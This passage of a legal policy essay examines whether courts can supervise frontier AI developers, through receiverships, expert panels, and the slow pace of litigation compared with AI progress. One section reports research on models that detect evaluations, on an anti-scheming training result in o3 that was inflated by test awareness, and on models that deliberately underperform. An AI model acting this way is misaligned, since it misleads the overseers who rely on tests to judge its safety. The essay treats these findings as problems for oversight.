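Much of the rise in the death rate probably has little to do with the quality of medical care. The share of prisoners aged 55 or over grew from 13% in 2015 to 21% in 2024, and drug overdose deaths rose from 15 in 2012 to 78 in 2024. California's death rate has also stayed close to the national rate throughout. A judge who relied on the death rate alone would unfairly conclude that the receivership had failed.

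The cost is easier to measure. In 2005 the state was spending a little over $1 billion a year on health care for about 164,000 prisoners, or roughly $6,000 each. The California State Budget's *Criminal Justice and Judicial Branch* (2026) sets aside about $4.2 billion for 2026–27, including mental health and dental care, for fewer than 88,000 prisoners, or about $48,000 each before adjusting for inflation. Kelso's *Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* (2026) puts the cost of the receiver's own office much lower, at $827,592 for the first four months of 2026.

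Kelso began returning prisons to state management in 2015. By June 2026 he had returned 31, three of which have since closed, and three remained under his control. In March he returned the California Health Care Facility, which houses many of the sickest prisoners. A state inspector rated its care inadequate in the same reporting period, so a return to state control does not guarantee good care. Recruitment is also still difficult. Fifteen prisons had filled less than three-quarters of their permanent posts for doctors and other primary care staff, though remote and contract staff covered many of the gaps.

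Mental health care in the same prisons took longer to reach receivership. A judge found it unconstitutional in 1995. The court later fined the state about $113 million for leaving clinical posts vacant, and appointed a separate receiver only in August 2025. Three candidates had already passed up the job, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Courts still order receiverships. A federal court ordered one for medical care in Arizona's prisons in February 2026, according to Clarke (2026), in *Federal Court Places Medical Care in Arizona Prisons Under Receivership*.

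### Rikers Island

A judge may wait years before imposing a receivership, as happened with New York City's jails on Rikers Island. In 2015 the city settled a lawsuit over guards' violence against detainees, and the court appointed a monitor. The Legal Aid Society, which represents the detainees, counts more than 50 reports from the monitor and four further orders from the court. In November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt of 18 provisions.

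Swain decided the following May to appoint a "remediation manager". The city tried to narrow the job, mostly without success, and she did not define it until November 2025. On January 27, 2026, fourteen months after the contempt finding, Swain (2026) chose Nicholas Deml, who had run Vermont's prisons for about four years. She gave Deml and the city three weeks to agree on his pay, staff and budget, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026).

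Deml's post is less than a full receivership, as Epicenter NYC explains, but it carries executive powers that the monitor never had. He replaces the mayor as the main decision-maker on major jail operations and works alongside the city's correction commissioner, according to Correctional News' *Federal Judge Names Nicholas Deml to Take Control of Rikers Island Operations*. It is too early to judge the results, less than a year after his appointment.

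Lack of money was not the main problem at Rikers. The city spent more than $550,000 per person in its jails in the 2021 fiscal year, according to its comptroller. In the same year, thousands of guards were failing to come to work.

### Jackson's water

Jackson, the capital of Mississippi, got an outside manager for its water system within months of a breakdown. Its main treatment plant failed in August 2022, and about 150,000 people lost reliable running water. That November, the city and the federal government agreed to an order from Judge Henry Wingate that put the system under an "interim third-party manager", Ted Henifin, an engineer who had run a large wastewater utility in Virginia. Congress provided $600 million, of which $150 million could go towards running the system.

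Some repairs were quick. In Henifin's first months, crews repaired a leak on an old golf course that had been losing about five million gallons a day for years. But old pipes keep breaking, and *The Consolidated Report of Activities for the quarter ended December 31, 2025* (Henifin, 2026) contains about 12 pages of precautionary boil-water notices.

Collecting payment has been harder than repairing pipes. Fewer than 65% of customers were paying by early 2026, and the system was losing about $1.2 million a month, SuperTalk reported. The $150 million had also run out, according to Courthouse News Service's *Jackson's water crisis*. According to a City of Jackson (2025) filing opposing the move, Henifin proposed a 12% price increase and warned that without it the system would default on its debts and raw sewage would flow into the streets. Opponents called the increase unaffordable in a city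 where one in four residents lives in poverty.

Wingate approved the increase in February 2026, adding $8 to $10 to the average monthly household bill. He also told the utility to try some of the city's ideas for collecting more money, according to the Clarke County Tribune. In the ruling (U.S. District Court, 2026), he described the court as operating in a "CEO capacity" and making executive decisions to keep the utility solvent. Residents can't vote him out, and their elected officials had opposed the increase. Money was still a main subject of *The Consolidated Report of Activities for the quarter ended March 31, 2026* (Henifin, 2026).

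### What helped

The better results in California and Jackson came under managers who knew what good service looked like, could find people to provide it, had public money, and had experience running large organisations. The table compares these four conditions with those at a frontier AI developer.

| | California prison health | Rikers | Jackson | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known standard | Ordinary medical practice | Professional rules on jails and force | Drinking-water rules | Largely missing for safety |
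| Willing staff | More after pay rises, but still short | Doubtful | Yes, many of them contractors | Can leave for competitors |
| Money | State budget | City budget | Federal grants, then bills | Investors and customers |
| Experienced manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few candidates, mostly at competitors |

Three cases are too few to prove that these conditions are sufficient, and Rikers had at least two of them for years under its old management. The most serious gap for AI is probably the lack of a standard. Henifin could test water for bacteria and compare the result with a legal limit, but the receiver of an AI developer would first have to decide which tests mattered.

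### A hypothetical: the first ninety days

Suppose a judge in California finds that an AI developer has repeatedly broken an order about containing its models, and appoints a receiver over the whole company with powers like those in Henderson's order. The company has several thousand employees and hundreds of millions of users. It rents its chips from cloud companies, does some classified work for the government, and spends more than it earns.

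On the first day, the receiver has to secure the model weights. The order gives her legal control, but whoever holds the administrators' passwords and hardware keys has practical control. She could block large transfers, require two people to approve any access, and replace old credentials, including those the company's AI agents use. She would need the company's own security engineers for this, because an outsider who cancelled the wrong credentials could shut down the products or the software that monitors the models. These steps would probably protect the weights from then on, with a few days' disruption. But she could never be sure that nobody had already copied them, because a two-terabyte model takes less than half an hour to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, and the hearings before her appointment would have given a thief weeks of warning.

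Cloud contracts often let a supplier stop service when a receiver takes over a customer. Bankruptcy law blocks most such clauses, but receivership has no automatic equivalent, so the judge would have to order the suppliers to continue while the receiver paid them. Most suppliers would probably be glad to continue. The bill is a bigger worry, because at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over the ninety days. If the contract sets minimum payments, the company would owe most of that even if the receiver stopped all training.

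Within a week the receiver would know whether the staff were staying. She could dismiss people but not make them work, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how quickly a threat to leave can spread. She could offer cash bonuses, as the court overseeing mental health care in California's prisons did for clinicians. But prisons can usually find another doctor eventually, whereas a few dozen researchers may be the only people who understand a particular training run. If they left, the company would lose much of its value, and she would lose the people best able to tell her whether its models were safe.

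The receiver could keep the products running, and would have good reason to, because they bring in money and some customers have built their own businesses on them. But the company changes its products constantly, and each change raises the kind of question the judge no longer trusted the managers to answer. Users would be left with a version with known faults if the receiver held back an update for testing, and many would switch to a competitor if she held back every update.

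Research is easy to pause. Engineers can save the state of a training run, stop the chips and later restart from the same point. The receiver could order this in her first week and lose mainly time. Deciding when to restart, or which other research should continue in the meantime, would be much harder. Work that reduces risk often looks like work that increases it, because testing whether a monitor can catch a dangerous model may require building such a model.

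The receiver would see little of the company's classified work. The executive branch decides who gets a security clearance, and a judge can't simply order it to give her one. Federal rules also require a contractor's senior manager to hold a clearance, so the government might suspend the classified work if she took over without one. More likely, employees with clearances would keep running it without her, and the court would have no oversight of what may be the most sensitive use of the company's models.

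Lenders could cause a crisis within the first month. Loan agreements often treat the appointment of a receiver as a default, which lets the lender demand all its money back. Investors who had promised further instalments might withhold them. The judge could temporarily stop creditors from seizing assets and let the receiver borrow by promising to repay the new lender first. But if the company spends $2 billion a month more than it earns (another invented figure), the receiver would need $6 billion for ninety days, and unlike Kelso, she could not send the bills to a state that collects taxes.

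The directors or creditors might also try to put the company into bankruptcy, where the law normally requires a receiver to hand over the property. The shareholders would probably lose much of their investment. The bankruptcy court would focus mainly on paying creditors, so a receivership imposed for safety could end with the weights being sold to the highest bidder.

Competitors would keep training models during the receivership, because the receiver would have no authority over them. By day ninety, they would have made three more months of progress, hired some of the company's researchers and won some of its customers. The public would be safer if those competitors were more careful than the company in receivership, but otherwise the risk would mostly have shifted to them.

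The receiver would probably still be learning how the company worked. Henderson gave his receiver 180 to 210 days just to write a plan. California Correctional Health Care Services' *Reports & Court Orders* shows that the court did not approve the final turnaround plan until June 2008, 26 months after the first receiver took office. A full receivership over an AI developer might therefore work as an emergency measure to secure the weights and stop training for a few weeks, but it looks like a bad way to run the company for years.

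### A receiver for testing and releases only

A judge could instead leave the managers in charge of money, staff, products and most research, and give a receiver control of safety testing and the decision to release a model. Limited receiverships are fairly common. California's prison receivership covers only medical care, and a judge in Washington, DC, created two limited receiverships within the city's child welfare system.

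The receiver would run the testing team and see incident reports as soon as the managers did, and each release would need her approval. She would need access to the weights for testing but would not have to manage them. The managers would still pay the cloud companies and negotiate with investors. Fewer employees would have a reason to leave, because most would keep the same bosses. Lenders would be less likely to demand repayment, though under a badly worded loan agreement, appointing even a limited receiver might count as a default. She would still have trouble with classified models, and competitors would still gain from every release she delayed.

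A receiver with only partial control depends on people who do not answer to her. In California, guards sometimes kept sick prisoners from seeing a doctor. The medical receiver still relies on the prison system to bring patients to appointments, and in 2026, 104 of the 864 vehicles used for this were out of service. The managers of an AI developer could obstruct testing just as easily by giving testers too few chips, or access to a model only days before its planned release. The court's order would have to reserve computing power and a minimum amount of time for tests.

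A receiver who controlled only public releases would also act too late to prevent dangers that arise in internal testing, as the Hugging Face breach did. The receiver would need authority over test environments and the company's own use of new models, perhaps including the power to pause a training run. Each added power would make the order more useful but bring it closer to a full receivership.

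California's unfair competition law allows judges to appoint receivers, but the plaintiff would still have to prove a violation connected with testing or releases. A misleading advertisement about ChatGPT's help with a family business would hardly justify putting a receiver in charge of a laboratory. The judge would also want evidence that an injunction, a monitor and fines had failed or would be useless. In a federal case with no such statute, the plaintiff would need a separate legal claim for the receivership to support, since the Supreme Court has said that a receivership "is not an end in itself". No one has clear statutory power to take over an AI developer, as bank regulators do with failing banks.

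Consent would remove most of these difficulties, as it did in Jackson. If OpenAI broke its agreement with California about its safety committee, Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, could ask a judge to let an outsider exercise the committee's power until the company showed that the committee was working properly. He would have a fairly strong argument, because OpenAI would lose control only over a decision it had already agreed to leave to somebody other than its managers.

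Even then, the receiver might refuse too many releases, because the public would blame her for a disaster after a release she approved, but few people would notice the benefits of a model she refused. If she did approve a harmful model, the company could tell later courts that an officer of the court had judged it safe. The order could reduce both problems by listing the tests to run and the results that would require her to approve a model. Without such a list, the managers would bring every refusal to the judge, who would have to decide whether they or the receiver had understood the model correctly.

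## Can judges learn enough about AI to supervise it?

Even the engineers who built a model find it hard to tell whether a receiver or the company's managers have understood it correctly. Legal scholars have disagreed for decades about whether judges can answer questions like this well. Their arguments are easiest to compare when applied to a single decision, such as whether a developer may release a new model.

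### Four views of what courts can do

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thought that some problems were unsuitable for courts however able the judge was. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) started from the premise that a court owes the people before it a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. That chance helps little when a problem is polycentric, like the one in California's prisons. He compared such a problem to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere. If a court set the price of aluminium, for example, a higher price would affect the right price for many other materials. A rise of three cents a pound might also affect different people from a rise of four, so the judge could not even say who was entitled to a hearing.

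Suppose the new model is very good at finding flaws in software. Releasing it to everyone would help both attackers and defenders. If the company gave the model only to approved security firms for the first month, large organisations could fix their systems first, but small ones might have to wait. A long delay might let a competitor release something similar with fewer safeguards. Each option would help some people and harm others, and few of them would be in court.

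Fuller admitted that nearly every case has some hidden effects of this kind. A judge might find a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. But if that crossing is like all the others, the railway would need underpasses along the whole line, and building them could kill more people than they saved. Similarly, two extra months of testing for one AI model might take staff away from monitoring the models already in use. Cases differ in how extensive these effects are, so a judge could reasonably decide whether a company ran the tests it had promised, but would be much less suited to deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. Fuller saw only two suitable methods for heavily polycentric problems, management and contract. A receivership is a form of management, and a consent decree is close to a contract.

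In his 1977 book *The Courts and Social Policy*, the lawyer and political scientist Donald Horowitz examined four cases in which judges had made social policy. *Review of “The Courts and Social Policy,” by Donald L. Horowitz* (Howard, 1978) summarises them. In one, about racial discrimination in Washington's schools, the remedy shrank until it required only equal spending per pupil on teachers' salaries. No good evidence showed that such spending improved pupils' results, and officials complied by transferring teachers of special subjects.

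Horowitz thought courts were bad at establishing how people would behave and had no routine for checking later whether a policy had worked. Both weaknesses would matter if a judge had to approve the release of an AI model. The danger depends partly on what users do with the model, and a programmer may connect it to new tools a month after release. The judge would not look again unless somebody filed a motion. In *Decreeing Organizational Change* (1983), Horowitz added that organisations run on informal relationships that courts do not see. At an AI developer, a safety team's real influence may depend on whether the engineers in charge of a training run listen to it, and a judge could not learn that from an organisation chart.

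Howard reasonably objected that Horowitz had chosen cases that went badly and had not compared courts with legislatures or agencies, which also misjudge problems and lose control of their subordinates. The comparison matters for AI because, without a regulator that licenses models, the alternative to a judge deciding about a release is usually the company deciding for itself. A court could be fairly bad at these decisions and still make better ones than a company that stands to earn billions from releasing the model.

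Abram Chayes, another Harvard professor, had already defended a larger role for judges in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). He described a new kind of lawsuit that concerned future conduct instead of a finished dispute, affected many people outside the courtroom and ended in an order the judge had to manage. He thought courts had several advantages in such cases. Judges are fairly independent, and they must respond to complaints that a bureaucracy could ignore. They may also be better informed than people assume, because each side has a strong incentive to produce evidence and attack the other side's, and the facts do not pass through layers of officials before reaching the judge.

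Epic's case against Apple supports Chayes, since the judge learned from Apple's internal documents what its managers had intended. In a dispute over a model's release, discovery could likewise reveal that employees had asked for more time to test it. But lawyers cannot obtain results from tests that nobody ran. Chayes himself questioned whether an unspecialised judge could make the predictions these cases require, and he called the results in school desegregation mixed at best.

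Charles Sabel and William Simon, both at Columbia, argued that judges had since found a way round much of this difficulty. According to Sabel and Simon (2004), in *Destabilization Rights*, courts supervising schools, prisons and police had moved away from long lists of fixed instructions. The newer orders set goals, required the defendant to measure its performance, and left it considerable freedom over methods. The parties compared the results with those of similar institutions and revised the goals as they learned. For an AI release, such an order might work like this:

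1. The developer, the plaintiffs and outside experts agree on a goal, such as a maximum share of staged attacks in which the model gives useful help with a cyberattack.
2. The developer chooses its own safeguards.
3. An outside team measures the share before release and every three months afterwards.
4. The parties compare the figure with those of other developers and tighten the goal when somebody does better.

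This is much easier for the judge, who would not have to know which safeguard works best. It would also have avoided PG&E's problem, because a goal based on fires would not have rewarded the company for clearing the easier miles. But Sabel and Simon were writing about public agencies, and they described their optimism as cautious and based on casual observation. A company has competitors and trade secrets, so it will be less willing than a school district to share what it learns. *Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) gives a little support for applying the approach to companies, because it compares public agency cases with bankruptcy, where courts already oversee the restructuring of failing companies.

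Fuller's objection is convincing for the decision to release a model, and Chayes is probably right that lawsuits are good at uncovering what a company knew. An order of the kind Sabel and Simon describe could use both insights, but only if someone can measure how dangerous a model is.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A 2025 order against OpenAI shows how a modest instruction can have effects throughout Fuller's web. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. They wanted evidence that people used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and they suspected that these users were more likely to delete their chats. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, until further notice.

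Judges routinely order companies not to destroy evidence, but this order affected hundreds of millions of people who were not parties to the case. Many of them had discussed their health, marriages or work with ChatGPT, believing they could delete the conversation. The order also conflicted with OpenAI's privacy promises and possibly with European law on deleting personal data. Some users asked to join the case to object, and Wang refused. Later in May she clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

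OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on September 26, though it had to keep most of what it had already saved. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

Wang's order to keep chats that users had deleted was defensible, because nobody can recover a chat once it is erased, and OpenAI stored the saved chats separately and let only a small legal and security team see them. But Wang imposed the order before the court had worked out whose conversations it would cover and whether a sample would be enough. A safety order would raise the same conflict with users' privacy, because a monitor looking for dangerous uses of a model would also want OpenAI to keep conversations that users thought they had erased. A judge could reduce the harm by asking the company's engineers, before signing the order,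 what they store, for how long and for which customers.

### Ways to get expert help

A judge who needs to understand a model has five main sources of help:

| Source | What the expert does | Can the parties challenge the expert? | Weakness in an AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts hired by each side | Testify for the side that pays them | Yes, by cross-examination | Many of the best qualified have ties to developers |
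| Court-appointed expert (Federal Rule of Evidence 706) | Studies a question and reports to everyone | Yes, by cross-examination | Few candidates are both neutral and current |
| Special master (Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53) | Holds hearings, recommends findings or checks compliance | Yes, by objecting to the judge | Cannot take over the judge's main decision |
| Technical adviser | Explains the subject to the judge, often in private | Often not | The parties may not hear a mistake they could correct |
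| Tutorial | Both sides teach the judge the basics | Yes, by answering each other | Covers mainly what is already agreed |

Courts rely mostly on the first. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if its methods were reliable. Judges may ask whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Florida's courts use the same approach, and California's use a similar one.

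Most evidence about frontier AI would do poorly on that list. Companies publish many of their safety tests without outside review, and nobody knows how often a clean result is wrong. A strict judge could exclude both a developer's expert who says the model is safe and a plaintiff's expert who predicts disaster. Because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, excluding both would usually help the developer. The test matters less at a preliminary injunction hearing, where federal judges can consider evidence that they would not admit at trial.

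A judge who admits two qualified experts must still decide which one to believe. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, complained that judges often have to sort through rival experts' claims without help. Reisinger (1998), in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*, distinguished two problems: some experts say what their side wants, and a judge may not understand the science even when everyone is honest. A court-appointed expert could help with both.

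Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert after hearing from the parties. The expert reports any findings to the parties, and each side can depose and cross-examine the expert. In most civil cases the parties share the cost. State courts can do something similar, and the notes to the federal rule mention California's provisions.

Judges rarely appoint their own experts. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed federal trial judges and found that only about one in five had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so just once. Most thought such experts could be useful, but they reserved them for exceptional cases and did not like to interfere with how the parties presented their evidence. Some noticed the need too late or could not find a neutral candidate. Cecil said that when the research began in 1990, there were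 more articles recommending court-appointed experts than appointments to study, according to CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*. The survey is old, but Sidak (2013), who had served as Judge Richard Posner's expert in a patent case, still called the practice rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*.

Judges have a legitimate reason to hesitate before appointing an expert. When judges in the survey did appoint one, the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's advice. The experts may have been right, but it may also be that a judge who needs an expert knows too little to disagree with one. In a case over a model's release, a single appointee with strong views on AI risk could in effect decide the outcome.

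A tutorial avoids that danger. In 2018 Judge William Alsup, who was then supervising PG&E, held one on climate science in a suit by San Francisco and Oakland against five oil companies. He gave both sides questions in advance and let each present its answers. Chevron's lawyer accepted the United Nations climate panel's conclusion that humans were the main cause of recent warming, so the basic science was hardly in dispute. Alsup then dismissed the case because he thought the other branches of government should deal with the problem. An AI tutorial could settle how training works and what a sandbox is in a day or so, but not whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

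### Why Microsoft's special master lost his job

A special master can spend months on a problem when a busy judge has only days for it. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed one in December 1997, after the government accused Microsoft of violating an earlier consent decree by requiring computer makers to install its web browser along with Windows. He chose Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who specialised in the internet, without either side's consent, and told him to propose findings of fact and legal conclusions by the end of May.

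Microsoft objected that Lessig was biased. It had found an email he had sent to Netscape, which made the main competing browser. In it, he complained that Microsoft's browser had interfered with his bookmarks and joked that he had sold his soul by installing it. Jackson dismissed the accusation, but the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Lessig's work in February 1998 and ended the appointment in June.

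The appeals court objected mainly that Jackson had delegated too much of his job. Lessig was to decide what the decree meant and whether Microsoft had broken it, which were the central questions in the case. The court did not accept that the technology's complexity justified this, because the Supreme Court had said in 1957 that an antitrust case's complexity was all the more reason for an experienced judge to hear it. The objection would not have applied to a master helping to carry out a remedy.

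Jackson still got Lessig's advice in the government's later antitrust case by inviting him to file a brief, which Microsoft could answer. A judge supervising an AI developer could set similar limits on a master, who could check logs, attend tests and recommend findings, while the judge decided what the order meant and whether the company had violated it. The parties would also have to search the old messages of candidates for master early on, because most AI researchers have shared opinions about the leading companies.

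### The breast implant panels

Court-appointed scientists did best in the litigation over silicone breast implants. By the mid-1990s, thousands of women were suing manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on leaking silicone. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal cases in Alabama, appointed an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist to review the evidence. The panel spent three days in July 1997 hearing the two sides' experts, according to Business Insurance's *Judge convenes medical panel to assess breast implant claims* (1997). In late 1998 it reported finding no convincing evidence that implants caused diseases affecting the whole body. The Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, reached much the same conclusion the following year.

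Robert Jones, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, used a faster method in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996). He appointed technical advisers to help him decide whether the plaintiffs' scientific evidence was admissible, a process he called unique in federal practice as far as he knew. That December, within months of choosing his advisers, he excluded the plaintiffs' evidence that implants caused such diseases, but he delayed the effect of his ruling until Pointer's panel had reported.

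*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes both experiments, including their problems, in enough detail for other judges to copy them. Pointer's panel took about two years and cost roughly $800,000. One member had financial dealings with an implant maker while serving, but Pointer kept him on. The panel gave its answer only after manufacturers had agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement in 1994 and Dow Corning, the largest of them, had filed for bankruptcy a year later.

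Even so, the panel correctly answered a hard scientific question that paid experts had left confused. It succeeded partly because the question stayed the same for two years and other scientists had already published large studies comparing women with and without implants. A panel studying an AI model would have no such studies to read, and the company might replace the model before the panel finished.

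### What makes AI harder to judge

Outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model only with the company's help, whereas implant researchers did not need a manufacturer's permission to study patients. A company can also learn more from an experiment than it reports, and a judge cannot order an experiment without knowing that it is possible. An appointed expert would therefore need the right to run new tests as well as to read the results of old ones.

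The number of tests limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If a model behaves properly in every one of *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Even that rate might be too high, because a product that handles a billion messages a day would produce about 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

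The second assumption no longer holds reliably. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for the human comparison group. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

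A model's ability to recognise tests can also make a safety measure look better than it is. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules had cut such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But references to being tested also became more common in the trained models' output, and the researchers found that this test awareness explained some of the improvement. A court that saw only the two percentages would probably conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

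A model might also hide what it can do. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published an experiment in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team tried to find out which. The second team could not reliably tell by questioning the models or by examining their internal workings. Further training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models' full ability, but further training sometimes improved the honest models too, which could lead to false accusations. A court order should therefore let the evaluator train a copy of the model, because an evaluator who can only send it questions may miss a great deal.

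The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which drew on more than 100 experts, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A failed test is still good evidence of danger, much stronger than the evidence of safety from a passed one, so a judge can rely on tests more confidently to stop a release than to approve one.

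Experts also disagree about the size of the risk to a degree that would be unusual in medicine. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics examine each other's arguments over about two months. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. They had far more time than a court hearing allows, and they weren't paid to argue for one side. A judge is therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement by listening to both sides for a week, and would do better to choose an order that makes sense on either view, such as one requiring stronger containment of test environments.

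Finally, a judge, like a receiver, would have no accepted safety standard to apply. Courts can sometimes set one themselves by finding a whole industry careless. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

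A judge could reason similarly about automated monitoring of test environments, which OpenAI already uses even though it takes extra computing power. But radios were cheap, and everyone knew they worked. A judge would find it harder to call a developer careless for releasing a model with a 0.5% failure rate on a test that another developer does not use.

### A framework for technology orders

Lawyers and researchers have begun to write guidance for judges in this position. The most detailed is *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a framework published in May 2026 by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the University of Southern California's Neely Center and Tech Justice Law, a group that sues technology companies. It is based on a review of nearly 100 earlier court orders and settlements about technology, tobacco, opioids, policing and other subjects, interviews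 with lawyers and researchers, and a two-day discussion of a draft with more than 60 experts.

They recommend combining three kinds of remedy. One changes the product, for example by banning a harmful design feature or making the safest setting the default. Another helps users protect themselves, with better controls and deadlines for answering their complaints. The third changes how the company makes decisions. The company would have a senior compliance officer, an independent monitor, and auditors with no financial reason to approve what they find. It would also have to stop paying bonuses for results that conflict with the order, as opioid makers had to stop rewarding staff for selling more pills.

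Chapman and colleagues left out staff training, a regular feature of Federal Trade Commission settlements, because they found no sign that it changes how companies design products. They also rejected another common remedy, relying mainly on users' consent, because people who see too many consent requests stop reading them.

Their proposals on measurement matter most for what a judge can learn. Lawyers have used companies' own studies of harm against them in court, and some companies have responded by cutting that research. Discovery can therefore leave a company knowing less about its own products, which is a drawback of the process Chayes admired. Under the framework, courts would order the research. A company would have to track specified harms and keep some users on an unchanged version of the product for at least 12 months, so that analysts could compare them with everyone else. Independent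 surveys would check the company's figures, and a public archive would hold documents from the litigation, as happened with the tobacco companies.

These measures suit cases where a chatbot harms many users slightly. Comparing two groups of teenagers can show that one sleeps worse, but not whether a model will help somebody build a weapon, because that harm is rare and would fall on both groups. Keeping some users on an old model for a year could also leave them with faults that the company has since fixed. The monitor, the protection for outside researchers and the changes to staff bonuses are more useful for the dangers described in Florida's motion.

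The evidence for the recommendations varies. Chapman and colleagues often point out that an earlier settlement contained a similar term. This shows that companies and judges will accept such a term, but not that it worked. Chapman and colleagues also acknowledge that monitors have had uneven results with police departments, that compliance reports can become formulaic, and that measurement orders are hard to run and suit attorneys general better than private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law also has a stake in strong remedies. In 2024 it filed the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company, according to its *Ensuring AI Safety*.

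The framework ties audits to the company's product cycle, so that auditors examine the version in use. For a carmaker, that might mean one audit a year. An AI developer can change a model several times a year, and if each audit took three months, auditors would often report on a version the company had already replaced.

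## Can courts act quickly enough?

A court order can go out of date as easily as an audit can. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, it criticised the single week of testing that the company allegedly gave GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI had retired that model from ChatGPT by then, and it has released at least two stronger ones since.

### How long the cases have taken

The table counts from the day the plaintiff filed. For matters that are still open, it counts up to December 5, 2026.

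| Case | Filed | First binding order | Trial court's final remedy | End of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doe v. OpenAI | April 10, 2026 | 3 days | None reported | None reported |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 1, 2026 | None after 187 days | None | Not begun |
| Musk v. OpenAI | August 5, 2024 | None; judge refused a preliminary injunction after 7 months | None; judge dismissed the claims after 21 months | Appeal announced |
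| Epic v. Apple | August 13, 2020 | 11 days | 13 months, but in force only after 41 | First round 41 months; contempt appeal open after 75 |
| Google search | October 20, 2020 | 61 months | 61 months | Open after 73 months |

Epic's first order was narrow. It stopped Apple from cutting off the tools Epic needed for its graphics software, but let Apple keep *Fortnite* out of the App Store. Musk first sued OpenAI in state court in February 2024 and then withdrew the case, so the dispute is about five months older than the table suggests.

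The judge in Highlands County is responsible for only part of the delay in Florida's case. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, and Florida asked on July 10 to have it sent back, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS). Florida called the move an attempt to delay, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on September 10 that Judge Aileen Cannon had sent the case back, about ten weeks after OpenAI moved it.

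Florida was slow too. It did not ask for an injunction until September 28, 119 days after suing. It then requested an ordinary temporary injunction, not an emergency one, as Walker and Lotz clarified in a correction. Judges often ask why a plaintiff who fears irreparable harm waited so long. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, lists no ruling. By December 5, the motion had been pending for 68 days.

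A federal court took 95 days to refuse Musk's request for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI. Alongside the ruling, Law360 lists filings from Microsoft, the US government, Delaware's attorney general and Encode, an advocacy group. A request to halt training at five companies would probably attract many more filings.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By mid-November 2026 it had released at least five more numbered versions (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), an average of one every three months or less. GPT-6 came out a little over a year after GPT-5.

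Version numbers are partly marketing, so a measure of ability is also useful. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. It reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November, Epoch reported in its newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend.

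| Wait | Length | New OpenAI versions, at one every 3 months | Rise in the best score, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining order (Doe) | 3 days | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ruling on a preliminary injunction (Musk) | 3 months | 1 | 4 |
| Florida's case so far | 6 months | 2 | 7 |
| Trial and judgment (Musk) | 21 months | 7 | 25 |
| Filing to an injunction in force (Epic) | 41 months | 14 | 48 |
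| Filing to final judgment (Google) | 61 months | 20 | 71 |

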